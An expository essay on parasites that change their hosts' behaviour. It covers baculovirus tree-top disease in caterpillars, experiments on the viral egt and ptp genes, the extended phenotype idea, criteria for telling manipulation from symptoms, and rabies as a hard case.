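# Parasite Manipulation of Host Behavior as Strategy Without a Strategist

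## Parasites that change what their hosts do

Some parasites change their hosts' behavior in ways that help the parasite reach its next host. One of the oldest known examples is a baculovirus, part of a large family of insect viruses, that infects caterpillars of the gypsy moth (which American entomologists now call the spongy moth). A healthy caterpillar hides from birds in soil or bark crevices by day and climbs into the foliage at night to feed. An infected one stays in the treetop in daylight and dies there. Its body liquefies and drips virus onto the leaves below, where other caterpillars eat it. Entomologists have known about the climbing for more than a century, according to Penn State's *Gypsy moth caterpillars hormonal slaves to virus gene*. German naturalists called it *Wipfelkrankheit*, or tree-top disease. *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts* (Masoudi,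 Joseph and Keyhani, 2024) uses the broader term "summit disease" for viral and fungal infections that make an insect climb to a raised place shortly before it dies.

The behavior works like a good plan for spreading the virus, because the caterpillar uses its last ability to walk to get above fresh leaves that other caterpillars will eat. The virus can't plan, though. It is a packet of genes in a protein coat, with no senses or nerve cells, and nothing in it could represent a tree or another caterpillar. Biologists attribute the fit between the behavior and the spread of the virus to natural selection acting on the virus over many generations. That explanation starts from how hard it is for a parasite to get from one host to another.

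### Getting from host to host

A parasite is classically defined as an organism that lives on or in another organism, its host, and usually harms it. Gardner, Brooks and Rohde, in *Introduction to Animal Parasitology*, also give a wider definition, in which the parasite depends on the host for some benefit, usually food, and the harm may be too slight to notice. Probably more than half of all species live this way. Parasitologists mostly study worms and single-celled organisms such as the malaria parasite, and leave viruses, bacteria and most fungi to other fields. This division is a convention, and a virus in a caterpillar is still a parasite. The word also covers parasitoids, insects such as certain wasps whose larvae feed on a living host and eventually kill it.

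A host provides food and shelter, but it does not last, so every line of parasites has to keep moving into new hosts. Bolek, Gustafson and Langford, in *Hosts, Reservoirs, and Vectors*, call any one parasite's chance of doing so exceedingly low and describe two filters. The parasite first has to meet a possible host, which depends on both being in the same place at the same time (the encounter filter). Then it has to survive and grow there, despite the host's immune system and with whatever resources the host's body offers (the compatibility filter). Many parasites overcome these odds by producing large numbers of offspring.

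A parasite can get past the encounter filter by changing what its host does. A caterpillar that dies in a treetop drips virus onto other caterpillars' food, while one that dies in a bark crevice does not, though it may hold just as much virus. Because a virus particle's chance of reaching a new host is so low, even a small increase in that chance can greatly increase the virus's reproduction. If one particle in a million normally reaches a new host (an invented figure), a change that gets two in a million through doubles the virus's reproduction.

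The caterpillar virus has a simple life cycle with one kind of host. Many worms and single-celled parasites need several kinds of host in a fixed order, and parasitologists name each host by its part in the cycle. The parasite reproduces sexually in the definitive host. Before that, it must pass through one or more intermediate hosts, where it develops and sometimes multiplies without becoming sexually mature. For the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, cats are the definitive hosts and rats and mice are intermediate hosts. The labels do not rank the hosts by importance. In human malaria, the mosquito is the definitive host and the person is the intermediate host.

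A dead-end host is one from which a parasite does not normally pass to another host. People become dead-end hosts of the rat lungworm, *Angiostrongylus cantonensis*, when they swallow infected slugs or snails on raw vegetables. The worms migrate to the brain, where they do serious damage and die without reaching another rat. A parasite leaves no descendants as a result of what it does to a dead-end host, so natural selection cannot favor an effect because of what it does in that host.

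Many parasites reach their next host when it eats their current one. This is called trophic transmission, and it puts the parasite at odds with its host's survival. *Toxoplasma* in a mouse, for example, cannot complete its life cycle until a cat eats the mouse. Wise de Valdez points out in *Behavioral Parasitology* that the kind of change that would help the parasite depends on the next host's diet. Cats already hunt mice, so weakening the mouse's defenses is enough. Sheep do not hunt ants, so a parasite that has to get from an ant into a sheep needs the ant to be somewhere that a sheep will swallow it by accident. One roundworm gets from ants into fruit-eating birds that do not normally eat ants. The rear end of an infected ant turns red, and the ant stays near clusters of red berries.

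The parasite can also die when a predator eats its host, either because the predator is the wrong species or because the parasite is still too immature to live in it.

### Selection in three steps

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed natural selection to explain how living things could come to look designed without a designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses the conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to inherit the advantage. Those conditions describe a single round of selection, and the full account adds that this round repeats many times.

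Take the caterpillar virus, with the details made up for simplicity. Viruses make copying errors, so the viruses in a forest vary. Suppose an error in one of them keeps its caterpillar on the leaves a little longer after dawn. Such errors occur whether or not they are useful, and most are useless or harmful. Copies of this virus inherit the error, and the caterpillars they infect die slightly higher up on average. More of the virus then lands on leaves that other caterpillars eat, so the variant produces, say, 10 percent more descendants than its rivals.

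The arithmetic of the third step is short. Let *p* be the variant's share of the virus population and *w* its rate of reproduction relative to its rivals, here 1.1. Its share in the next round is

*p*′ = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

which amounts to multiplying the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *w* every round. A variant that starts out as one virus in a thousand makes up half the population after about 73 rounds. After about 145 rounds it is all but one in a thousand. This leaves out luck, which matters a good deal while a variant is rare and can wipe out even a useful one.

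A single change of this sort would only produce a caterpillar that lingers. Small effects add up because each useful error arises in a population where the last one is already standard. Darwin's hardest case was the vertebrate eye, which he thought could have evolved from a light-sensitive patch through a long series of slight improvements. Manipulation may have had an easier start than the eye, since hosts already do most of what it requires. Uninfected gypsy moth caterpillars, for example, climb every night. Starks (2026), in *Zombies without puppeteers*, suggests that infection may at first only trigger an existing host response that happens to suit the parasite, and that parasites may later evolve ways to strengthen or prolong it.

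Darwin compared natural selection to the work of breeders, who decide which pigeons or dogs will reproduce. In both cases some variants leave more descendants than others, but a breeder has a goal. In the forest, no one chooses which virus reproduces. That depends on whether it lands where a caterpillar eats it. The result looks chosen because the variants that did worse have mostly disappeared.

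Host manipulation seems to have evolved many times. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer-Hahmann, 2026) combined 207 studies of parasitic worms that must have their current host eaten by the next one, covering 82 kinds of worm and 80 kinds of host. A worm's place in the family tree explained little about how strongly it affects its host, which fits repeated, independent origins. However, the analysis included any change that could plausibly help transmission, and some of those changes may be side effects of illness.

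### What counts as manipulation

Applied to parasites, manipulation means a change in host behavior that a parasite causes and that natural selection favored because it helps the parasite survive or spread. Part of this concerns the present: without the parasite, the host would not be doing it. The rest concerns history, namely why parasites with this effect are the ones still around. (A gene in the virus that acts on the behavior of a caterpillar has what biologists call an extended phenotype, an effect outside the body that carries the gene.)

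A behavioral change can help a parasite spread now even if selection did not favor the change for that effect. For example, an infected animal may be slow because it is sick, which makes its slowness a by-product. Wise de Valdez uses the neutral words "alteration" and "modification" for any behavioral change caused by a parasite, whoever benefits. Sometimes the host does. House flies that move somewhere hot soon after a fungus infects them are more likely to survive, so the move looks like the fly's own defense.

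Even a clear benefit to the parasite does not prove manipulation, since the benefit might be a coincidence. Starks uses the term "passive manipulation" for a host response that infection triggers and that happens to help the parasite. Under the definition given here, that response is a by-product and becomes manipulation only once selection has favored parasites for causing it.

In ordinary speech, "manipulation" means something people do to each other, through guilt trips, flattery or nagging, or by making someone doubt their own judgment. Philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion and from rational persuasion, which works by giving someone reasons. They agree on little else. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reports that some think manipulation bypasses a person's reason, while others treat it as a kind of trickery or pressure. Many accounts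 require the manipulator to have an intention. The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks it is enough to influence people while disregarding whether the method shows them any reason to go along, but this still requires a manipulator who could have considered that.

A virus fits none of these accounts. It gives the caterpillar no reasons, good or bad, and it has no aim to hide. Nor does it deceive in the way a liar does, by trying to plant a false belief. The encyclopedia allows that a morally neutral sense of the word may be the better one for studying how organisms affect each other's behavior, and biologists use it in that sense. (Much of the recent philosophical interest comes from worries about technology, AI included, where it is less obvious which sense applies.)

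Calling this strategy without a strategist is a claim about its causes. The lack of intent does not reduce the harm to a caterpillar that climbs a tree, since baculoviruses almost always kill their hosts, but it does affect what to expect next. If caterpillars evolved a way of not climbing, the virus could not think of another scheme, as a person could. The virus population would have only the variants that copying errors happened to supply, and perhaps none of them would help.

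### The main cases

A handful of parasites account for much of what biologists know, and argue about, in this field:

- Baculoviruses: infected caterpillars climb, die high on the plant and shed virus onto the leaves below.
- Rabies virus: infected mammals can become far more aggressive, and the virus passes on in the saliva of a bite.
- *Toxoplasma gondii*: infected rats and mice lose some of their fear of cats.
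- *Ophiocordyceps* fungi: infected carpenter ants leave the nest, climb a plant and bite onto it before they die, and a stalk then grows out of the body and releases spores.
- *Entomophthora muscae*, another fungus: infected flies climb, stick to the surface by their mouthparts, raise their wings and die around sunset.
- Hairworms: these long, thin worms grow inside crickets and other insects, which then enter water, where the worms come out and reproduce.
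- The lancet fluke, *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*: ants carrying this flatworm clamp their jaws onto blades of grass when the temperature drops, and sheep or cattle swallow them while grazing.
- Thorny-headed worms: infected pillbugs and small freshwater crustaceans end up where birds find them more easily.
- *Xenos vesparum*, an insect that lives inside paper wasps: infected workers desert their nest and gather elsewhere with others, and the parasites mate there.
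- The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*: it stings a cockroach in the brain, and the cockroach becomes a live food supply for the wasp's larva.

The viruses, the fungi and *Toxoplasma* have no nervous system, but the worms and insects do. Of all these parasites, the jewel wasp looks most like a strategist. It first stings a cockroach in the thorax, briefly paralyzing it and so holding it still for a second sting into the brain. According to *A perspective on neuroethology*, the wasp directs this second sting with great precision, perhaps guided by what it feels through its stinger. When the paralysis wears off, the cockroach can move but does not try to escape. For days it rarely starts walking on its own, as *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion* describes.

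Unlike a virus, the wasp senses what it is doing and may adjust. But biologists do not suppose that it knows what a brain is or worked out that a larva would need living food. The lancet fluke has a nervous system too, and nobody thinks it has beliefs about sheep. Selection over many generations of wasps can account for the venom and the stinging routine, just as selection on viruses can account for the caterpillar's climbing.

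Starks appeals here to Morgan's Canon, an old rule from the study of animal minds that an action should not be attributed to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could produce it. Starks applies the same caution to mechanisms, and objects to the usual talk of zombies and puppet masters because it suggests a controller sending instructions to the host. For most of these parasites, nobody has yet shown what such instructions would consist of. In *Baculoviruses manipulate host lipid metabolism via adipokinetic hormone signaling*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) still describe the mechanisms of host manipulation as poorly understood, even though they work on tree-top disease, where biologists have made more progress than in most cases.

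## The extended phenotype, tested on a virus gene that makes caterpillars climb

A caterpillar with tree-top disease climbs using legs, nerves and muscles that its own genes helped to build. But the climb can also be a trait of the virus, according to the argument the biologist Richard Dawkins made in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), a book about how far the effects of genes reach. Nobody can trace most of Dawkins's examples to specific genes, according to National Geographic's *Liquefying virus uses one gene to make caterpillars climb*, but in 2011 researchers traced the climbing to a gene in the gypsy moth virus.

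### Dawkins's argument

An organism's phenotype is the sum of its observable traits, such as color, size, chemistry and behavior. Biologists ordinarily attribute those traits to the genes inside the same body. To explain natural selection, Dawkins instead defined a gene's phenotype as the set of its effects that influence its own replication. He focused on genes because their copies can last for millions of years after the bodies that carried them die, and one version of a gene becomes more common than another because of its effects. A gene that alters the shape of a bird's foot also alters its footprints, but if footprints make no difference to how many young the bird raises, they don't help explain why the gene spread.

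The next premise is that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body that carries it. A gene directly specifies only a molecule, usually a protein, and every visible trait depends on further steps. Even eye color takes several, since the protein has to affect the making of a pigment and the pigment has to collect in the iris. A beaver's dam takes more. Genes influence how the beaver's brain grows, the brain controls how the beaver piles up branches, and the dam holds back a pond where the beaver is safer. If beavers with one version of a gene build better dams and so raise more young, selection favors that version because of its effect on the dam, just as it could favor a gene for sharper teeth. Dawkins saw no reason to exclude effects outside the animal's body.

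A gene's chain of effects can also run through another animal. A parasite's gene specifies a protein, the protein alters the host's chemistry, the host behaves differently, and more copies of the gene reach new hosts. The host's behavior is then part of the parasite gene's phenotype. The two animals don't have to be in contact. A cuckoo chick's begging affects how much food its foster parents bring, so their feeding trips can be part of the chick's extended phenotype.

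The caterpillar's own genes also influence climbing, so selection on the virus and selection on the caterpillar can push the behavior in opposite directions.

As with any trait, natural selection can shape a parasite's effect on host behavior only if genetic differences between parasites cause differences in what their hosts do, and those behavioral differences affect how well the parasites spread. Dawkins later used the same requirement to limit the idea, arguing that a building is not part of its architect's extended phenotype, because a good building does not make particular versions of the architect's genes more common.

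Dawkins's argument suggests an experiment in which a biologist alters one gene in a parasite, leaves the rest alone and sees whether the host behaves differently. Dawkins did not claim that a gene works alone, or that it contains a description of the behavior it affects. His argument also doesn't rule out that a change in behavior is a by-product of infection.

### An enzyme that disables a hormone

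The gene biologists have tested most thoroughly in this way acts on molting. A caterpillar must shed its skin several times to reach full size, and the stages between molts are called instars. The hormone 20-hydroxyecdysone triggers each molt.

Baculoviruses carry a gene, *egt*, for an enzyme called ecdysteroid UDP-glucosyltransferase (EGT). The enzyme takes a sugar from a carrier molecule, UDP, and attaches it to one of this hormone's hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom), which disables the hormone. Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015) explain in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* that the caterpillar then does not molt and goes on eating, which may mean that it produces more virus.

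There was reason to think this could affect behavior too. Masoudi and colleagues note that the hormone normally reaches the nervous system, where it influences daily rhythms. It also helps bring about molting in places where the insect is likely to survive. They add that baculoviruses may have acquired *egt* from insects.

### Six viruses in tall bottles

Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011), in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, tested whether *egt* causes tree-top disease in gypsy moth caterpillars. They infected newly molted fourth-instar caterpillars with one of six versions of the virus. Two were natural strains with a working *egt* gene. Another two had *egt* interrupted by a foreign gene, which coded for the enzyme beta-galactosidase in one virus and a human blood protein in the other. The researchers made the last two by removing the foreign gene from a disrupted virus and putting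 *egt* back. A control group received an injection with no virus.

Each caterpillar lived alone in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and fiberglass screen lining the sides for climbing. Caterpillars infected with either natural strain of the virus died high in the bottle. Those infected with a virus whose *egt* gene had been disrupted died low, and those infected with a virus in which the gene had been restored died high.

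The restored viruses control for unnoticed damage from genetic engineering. Such damage might have stopped the climbing, but putting *egt* back would not have repaired it. Using two unrelated foreign genes also makes it unlikely that either one stopped the climbing.

The *egt* gene seems to have affected where caterpillars ended up more than whether they ever climbed. Early and midway through the infection, caterpillars behaved much the same with or without *egt* in their virus. Late in the infection, those whose virus lacked the gene went back down to the bottom of the bottle and died there, while the others stayed up.

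Hoover and colleagues suggested another explanation for their result. An unusually low level of the hormone might leave an infected caterpillar less ill, and so able to keep seeking leaves for longer. Dawkins's argument would still apply, because it sets no limit on how indirect the route from gene to behavior may be. But the gene would then affect the caterpillar's ability to climb rather than its preference for high places.

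### The same gene in other viruses

Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease*, tested whether *egt* is a general cause of the disease by removing it from AcMNPV, a baculovirus with many host species. They infected cabbage loopers and beet armyworms, and removing the gene did not change where either kind of caterpillar died. Armyworms that molted after infection died high up, and those that did not molt died low. Ros and colleagues concluded that *egt* is not a gene for this extended phenotype in baculoviruses generally.

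The beet armyworm also has its own baculovirus, SeMNPV, which infects no other species, and in this virus *egt* does affect climbing. Han and colleagues kept infected third-instar armyworms singly in glass jars 12 centimeters high, with mesh to climb and a light above, and recorded their positions twice a day. In each group, 52 to 59 caterpillars died of the infection. Those given the complete virus started to climb about 52 hours after infection and died high in the jar. Those given a virus without *egt* died low, and putting the gene back into the virus restored the climbing.

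The reason seems to be that armyworms without *egt* in their virus died too early to climb. They began dying at 43 hours, and almost all of them were dead by 52 hours, when those with the complete virus started climbing. In a separate survival test at the same dose, caterpillars lived for 74 hours on average with the complete virus and 65 hours without *egt*. This fits the explanation less well, because 65 hours would have been long enough to begin climbing if climbing had started when it did in the jars. Han and colleagues leave open whether EGT also contributes in some other way.

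They also reinterpreted the gypsy moth experiment. Gypsy moth caterpillars feed in the canopy and move down to molt. In their view, a virus with *egt* blocks the molt, so the caterpillar stays in the canopy and dies there, whereas a caterpillar infected with a virus lacking *egt* goes down to molt and dies there. This would explain why the caterpillars in the bottles returned to the bottom late in the infection. Hoover's own suggestion, reported by National Geographic, was instead that the virus disables just enough hormone to trigger the climb that precedes a molt without triggering the molt itself.

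Blocking a descent might explain the difference that *egt* makes in the bottles, but it cannot fully explain tree-top disease in this species. Bhattarai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Phototransduction and circadian entrainment are the key pathways*, followed 36 infected gypsy moth caterpillars that did not molt between infection and death. The caterpillars were at an average height of 17.5 centimeters six days after infection and 34.6 centimeters twelve hours later. Over those twelve hours, survival fell from 90 to 35 percent. The caterpillars were therefore climbing shortly before they died, which a blocked descent does not explain.

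Studies conflict on whether *egt* affects climbing in cotton bollworms infected with their virus. *Baculoviruses hijack the visual perception of their caterpillar hosts* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study in which the gene had no effect, while Masoudi and colleagues cite one in which reducing the gene's activity reduced climbing.

Even in the gypsy moth, where *egt* clearly affects climbing, it is hard to say why the virus has the gene. Nearly all baculoviruses of moths and butterflies carry it, including some whose hosts climb just as high without it. Selection could have favored *egt* because caterpillars that keep eating produce more virus, in which case its effect on climbing would be a by-product. Height at death doesn't show why selection favored the gene, so researchers would need to count how many new caterpillars the virus infects with and without *egt*, and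 separate the benefit of height from the benefit of producing more virus.

### A different gene for restlessness

Besides climbing, infected caterpillars often move about more, and this extra movement depends on another viral gene, *ptp*. It codes for a protein tyrosine phosphatase, an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from other proteins. Cells use such changes to switch proteins on and off.

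van Houte, Ros and colleagues (2012), in *Protein Tyrosine Phosphatase-Induced Hyperactivity Is a Conserved Strategy*, put beet armyworms one at a time on a flat surface measuring 120 by 90 centimeters and filmed each for ten minutes. One and two days after infection with AcMNPV, they moved about as far as healthy ones. On the third day, infected caterpillars covered 82 centimeters on average and healthy ones 49. The team then compared viruses on that day:

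| Infection | Average distance in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 33 cm |
| Complete virus | 58 cm |
| Virus without *ptp* | 30 cm |
| Virus with *ptp* restored | 64 cm |
| Virus with *ptp* altered so that the enzyme does not work | 28 cm |

Deleting *ptp* did not significantly change how infectious the virus was or how fast it killed, so weaker infection alone does not explain the difference in movement. Results from the virus with the inactive enzyme show that, in this pairing of virus and host, the enzyme must be active to affect movement.

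Katsuma, Koyano and colleagues (2012), in *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase*, found that the silkworm virus needs the PTP protein to cause hyperactivity but does not need the protein's enzyme activity. The protein is also a structural part of the virus particle, and without it the virus multiplied less in the silkworm's brain. The armyworm and silkworm viruses' versions of the protein are 97 percent similar, but they appear to affect movement in different ways.

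The gene probably came from a moth or butterfly. Van Houte and colleagues compared *ptp* sequences from viruses and insects and concluded that an ancestral baculovirus most likely acquired the gene once from a host. They also describe an earlier experiment in which adding the silkworm's own version of the gene to a silkworm virus that lacked *ptp* partly restored the hyperactivity.

Extra wandering might spread the virus over more leaves, but van Houte and colleagues point out that it could instead benefit the caterpillar's relatives by carrying the virus away from them.

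Hyperactivity and climbing are separate effects. The gypsy moth virus has no *ptp* gene, and armyworms infected with AcMNPV die just as high up when the virus lacks *ptp*.

Infection changes a silkworm's ordinary pattern of movement. Hikida and Katsuma (2021), in *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation*, photographed six infected and six healthy silkworms every three seconds for 24 hours in each of two experiments. Healthy silkworms alternate between moving and resting. Infected ones started moving about as often, but moved faster and for longer. Late in the infection, they also left their food and moved along the edge of the dish. A protein from the silkworm's brain contributes to this restlessness. Feng, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Chemosensory protein 3 is a brain host factor*, found that infected silkworms moved less when the amount of this protein was reduced,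 though still more than healthy ones.

### Climbing toward the light

Light usually reaches a plant from above, so an infected caterpillar that climbs could be following the light or just moving upward. *Baculovirus infection triggers a positive phototactic response* (2014) separated these possibilities by lighting armyworms infected with SeMNPV from above or below. They died near the top of the jar when the light came from above and at the bottom when it came from below. In healthy armyworms, vertical movement did not depend on light.

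Liu and colleagues studied this in much more detail in the cotton bollworm. They filmed infected caterpillars in glass tubes 30 centimeters tall and found that their average height rose by about 4.6 millimeters an hour in daylight and 0.8 in the dark. They then lit only the top, middle or bottom of the tubes, with 40 caterpillars for each position. The higher the light, the higher the infected caterpillars died. The same happened on living cotton plants about 45 centimeters tall, where most of the caterpillars died on the lower half when the lamp was at the base. In tubes laid on their side, infected caterpillars mostly stayed in the lit part and healthy ones in the dark part.

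Caterpillars see with six simple eyes on each side of the head. From the second day after infection, the bollworms' eyes gave a stronger electrical response to flashes of light. Liu and colleagues destroyed the eyes of some caterpillars and made a similar wound beside the eyes of others, to control for the injury itself. Blinded infected caterpillars almost stopped moving toward light, and they died lower than infected ones that could see. They died at about the same height as infected caterpillars kept in constant darkness.

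The team also found that infection increased the activity of several of the caterpillar's vision genes, including two for light-sensitive proteins and one for a channel that helps turn light into a nerve signal. Disabling any of these three made infected caterpillars die at lower heights. The number that moved toward a light fell by roughly half, according to Science News Explores' *Infected caterpillars become zombies that climb to their deaths*.

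These experiments show that an infected bollworm has to see light to climb normally. They do not yet meet Dawkins's requirement, because the researchers altered only the caterpillar's genes. Lorena Passarelli, a virologist who did not take part, told Science News that the viral genes behind the attraction to light are unknown (*How a virus turns caterpillars into zombies*). The attraction is a well-described effect of infection, but meeting the requirement would take finding a change in the virus that alters it.

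Infection also disturbs the caterpillar's daily clock. Bhattarai and colleagues found that two core clock genes in healthy gypsy moth caterpillars were much more active by day than at night. Three days after infection, both genes were active day and night, and by the sixth day each peaked twice in 24 hours. It is unclear whether the disturbed clock helps cause the climb, since a dying insect's clock might run badly anyway.

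### Fuel for the climb

A long climb also takes energy. Zhu and colleagues studied how infected bollworms use their fat, which insects store in a tissue called the fat body. Adipokinetic hormone triggers the release of this fat, much as glucagon releases stored energy in mammals. Infection raised the activity of the genes for both of the bollworm's versions of the hormone. The fat droplets shrank, and free fatty acids increased as the stored fat broke down.

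To see whether this affected climbing, Zhu and colleagues fed some infected caterpillars a diet with 10 percent coconut oil. These caterpillars died higher than those on normal food, and also sooner, with more virus in them. Silencing the genes for either hormone or for their receptor made caterpillars survive better, produce less virus and die lower down. Injecting the hormones made caterpillars die higher again. So living longer doesn't explain why bollworms climb higher, although it seems to explain why armyworms infected with SeMNPV do.

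But these treatments changed several things at once. Silencing the hormone genes also made healthy caterpillars crawl less, and it reduced the amount of virus in infected ones. Fat may simply be fuel that any active caterpillar needs, or more fat may lead to more virus, which may increase climbing through some other mechanism. Zhu and colleagues think both extra energy and extra virus contribute.

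In another experiment, reported in *Divergent Behavioral Phenotypes and Transcriptomic Reprogramming*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether any serious infection would make a caterpillar climb. They gave gypsy moth caterpillars a baculovirus, a bacterium or a fungus and put them in columns 60 centimeters tall, with three groups of 20 for each treatment. Caterpillars with the virus stayed significantly higher than uninfected ones from 24 hours after infection until the test ended at 72 hours. Those with the bacterium were slightly higher at 72 hours only, and those with the fungus at 48 hours only.

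This counts against the idea that caterpillars climb whenever they are ill, but the infections were not equally heavy. Viral sequences made up 21 to 26 percent of the genetic material the researchers read from the virus group, while the bacterium accounted for 3 to 4 percent in its group and the fungus for about 2 percent. The researchers also measured how high the caterpillars were during the first three days, not how high they were when they died.

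### What "a gene for climbing" can mean

When geneticists call something a gene for a trait, they mean that a difference in the gene makes a difference to the trait, other things being equal. Dawkins illustrated this with reading. No gene contains instructions for reading, which takes a brain, years of teaching and something to read. But if a mutation in one gene left people unable to read, the normal version could fairly be called a gene for reading.

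In this sense *egt* is a gene for dying high up, at least in gypsy moth caterpillars infected with the gypsy moth virus. The claim has to name both the virus and the host, because the same kind of gene makes no difference to height in an armyworm infected with AcMNPV. We can still call *egt* a cause in the gypsy moth, since a cause can depend on other conditions to have its effect.

The caterpillar had most of what produces the climb before the virus arrived: legs, eyes that respond to light, a store of fat, and a habit of moving up and down between feeding and molting. EGT attaches a sugar to a hormone in the same way whether the caterpillar is going up or down. When the lamp is moved to the bottom of the plant, infected armyworms and bollworms go there and die, which would not be expected if they were carrying out a stored plan to reach the top.

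## Telling manipulation from a symptom of disease, with rabies as the hard case

A rabid dog that attacks other dogs can infect them through its saliva, so its aggression could be manipulation by the virus. But rabies is also a fatal brain infection, and a dog with a badly disturbed brain might bite even if biting did nothing for the virus. The same infection leaves some dogs weak and quiet, and it makes people choke when they try to drink. Biologists have to consider other explanations before calling any of these changes manipulation.

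### Three explanations for a changed host

When infection changes an animal's behavior, selection may have favored the change in the parasite, in the host or in neither.

A change in an infected animal's behavior is a parasite adaptation, which is what manipulation means here, if selection favored parasites that cause it. It is a host adaptation if selection favored animals that respond to infection this way. Some caterpillars, for example, eat more plant toxins when they have parasites. In *Self-Medication as Adaptive Plasticity*, Singer, Mace and Bernays (2009) predict that if this is self-medication, infection should trigger the behavior, which should help infected caterpillars but harm healthy ones. If the toxins did not harm healthy caterpillars, they might just be good food. A response can also help the host's relatives. In cage experiments described in *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*,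 monarch butterflies preferred to lay their eggs on medicinal plants, which could protect their offspring from infection.

A change in host behavior is a by-product if selection favored it in neither the parasite nor the host. *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites* explains how a by-product could look like manipulation. A parasite takes energy from its host, and a hungry host spends more time feeding and less time avoiding predators. Predators then catch it more easily, which helps a parasite that needs its host to be eaten. If hunger alone made the host bold enough, selection would not favor parasites that changed its behavior in any further way.

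An injury can produce part of what looks like manipulation. Paper wasps infected with *Xenos vesparum* desert their nests, so Starks put a two-millimeter piece of sterile nylon into the abdomen of one worker from each of 13 nests, and handled a second worker from each nest without implanting anything. Six of the 13 wasps with nylon deserted, compared with one of the 13 that were only handled. This small pilot experiment did not reproduce the later behavior of infected wasps, which gather together and survive the winter, but it suggests that a wasp may leave its nest without any signal from a living parasite.

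### Four criteria for an adaptation

The parasitologist Robert Poulin thought that biologists were too often calling changes in infected animals adaptive on intuition. Poulin (1995), in *Adaptive changes in the behaviour of parasitized animals*, proposed four criteria, which apply to host adaptations as well as parasite adaptations:

- Complexity: a change with several coordinated parts is less likely to be an accident than a simple rise or fall in activity. Showing this takes a detailed comparison with healthy animals, and preferably also with animals that have some other illness.
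- Fit to a function: the change should look designed for what it supposedly does. For a parasite adaptation, researchers can check whether it begins when the parasite is ready to leave and whether it favors the route the parasite uses.
- Independent origins: if the same change has evolved several times in separate lines of parasites or hosts, coincidence becomes a weaker explanation. This takes a family tree, because related parasites may simply have inherited the effect from a common ancestor.
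- A gain in fitness: the change should make the parasite or the host leave more descendants. For a parasite that has to be eaten, researchers can offer infected and uninfected prey to the right predator and count how many of each it catches.

None of these criteria is enough alone. A complex sequence may already exist in the host, and a gain in fitness may be a coincidence. A simple change can also be an adaptation, since selection could favor a virus that only kept a caterpillar on the leaves a little longer. Most of the published cases Poulin surveyed were simple increases or decreases in something the host already did. Most had no demonstrated benefit to parasite or host, and few met more than two of the criteria.

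### How often researchers measured the benefit

Twenty years later, researchers had still not tested most cases for a benefit to the parasite. *Host Manipulation by Parasites* (Poulin and Maure, 2015) reviewed work on parasitic worms that need a predator to eat their current host. Of the 138 host-parasite combinations studied, researchers had tested only 26 to see whether infection made predators more likely to catch the host.

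The share of studies that used experimental infections also fell, from about half in the 1990s to fewer than 10 percent in the early 2010s. The decline matters because a bold animal caught in the wild may have picked up the parasite by being bold. Researchers can rule that out by infecting animals chosen at random.

Published studies may also exaggerate how strongly parasites affect their hosts. Poulin (2000), in *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, collected 137 comparisons of infected and uninfected animals and found that the reported effects had shrunk over time. The decline appeared in the 107 comparisons where the parasite needed a predator to eat its host (a correlation of −0.39 between year and size of effect). The 30 where the parasite had no obvious use for the change showed no significant trend. Researchers and journals may have been reluctant to publish weak results while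 the idea of manipulation was new. Or early researchers may have happened to study the strongest manipulators. Poulin found only 14 estimates of how much a parasite's effect on its host increased transmission, and five of the first six came from thorny-headed worms, whose effects are unusually large.

A dramatic change in behavior is not good evidence of manipulation either. *Comparing mechanisms of host manipulation* describes an earlier analysis by Poulin in which the parasites with the largest effects on behavior were roundworms that do not depend on a predator eating their host. This is a reason for caution about rabies, which also changes behavior dramatically.

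### From the bite to the saliva

Rabies virus usually enters the body when an infected animal's bite pushes saliva into muscle. *Lyssaviruses and the Fatal Encephalitic Disease Rabies* describes how the virus can multiply slowly there before entering a nerve. The nerve cell's transport system carries it along the fiber to the cell body, where it makes copies of itself. These cross to the next nerve cell, and the process repeats until the virus reaches the brain. In people, symptoms begin about two months after the bite on average, though the delay ranges from weeks to a year, according to *Neurotropic virus infections as the cause of immediate and delayed neuropathology*.

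After multiplying in the brain, the virus travels back out along nerves to the salivary glands, skin, hair follicles and muscles, as *Rabies in Military Personnel* explains, but it normally spreads to another animal through saliva. By then the host has little time left to pass it on. Hampson, Dushoff and colleagues (2009) found in *Transmission Dynamics and Prospects for the Elimination of Canine Rabies* that dogs that died of rabies in rural Tanzania had been infectious for an average of 3.7 days.

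Rabies kills nearly every person who develops symptoms, yet their brains show only mild damage and little loss of nerve cells. The virus seems to disrupt how nerve cells work more than it destroys them. This disruption could change behavior in a specific way, but a general breakdown in signaling could also make an animal behave strangely.

### Furious and paralytic rabies

Dogs with furious rabies, the familiar form, are agitated and attack. Dogs with paralytic rabies show little or no aggression, their jaws hang open and their hind legs grow weak. Shuangshoti, Thepa and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced viral burden in paralytic compared to furious canine rabies*, cite observations of 957 rabid dogs quarantined until they died. About two-thirds had the furious form, and the proportion is similar in people who catch rabies from dogs.

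Shuangshoti and colleagues looked for a cause by examining the brains of five furious and five paralytic dogs soon after the first signs of illness. The furious dogs had more virus in many parts of the brain, including the cerebral cortex. The paralytic dogs had much more inflammation in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. The researchers suggest that the immune response there may slow the virus's spread into the rest of the brain. The study had only ten dogs and no experimental treatment, so it could not establish that the inflammation causes the paralytic form.

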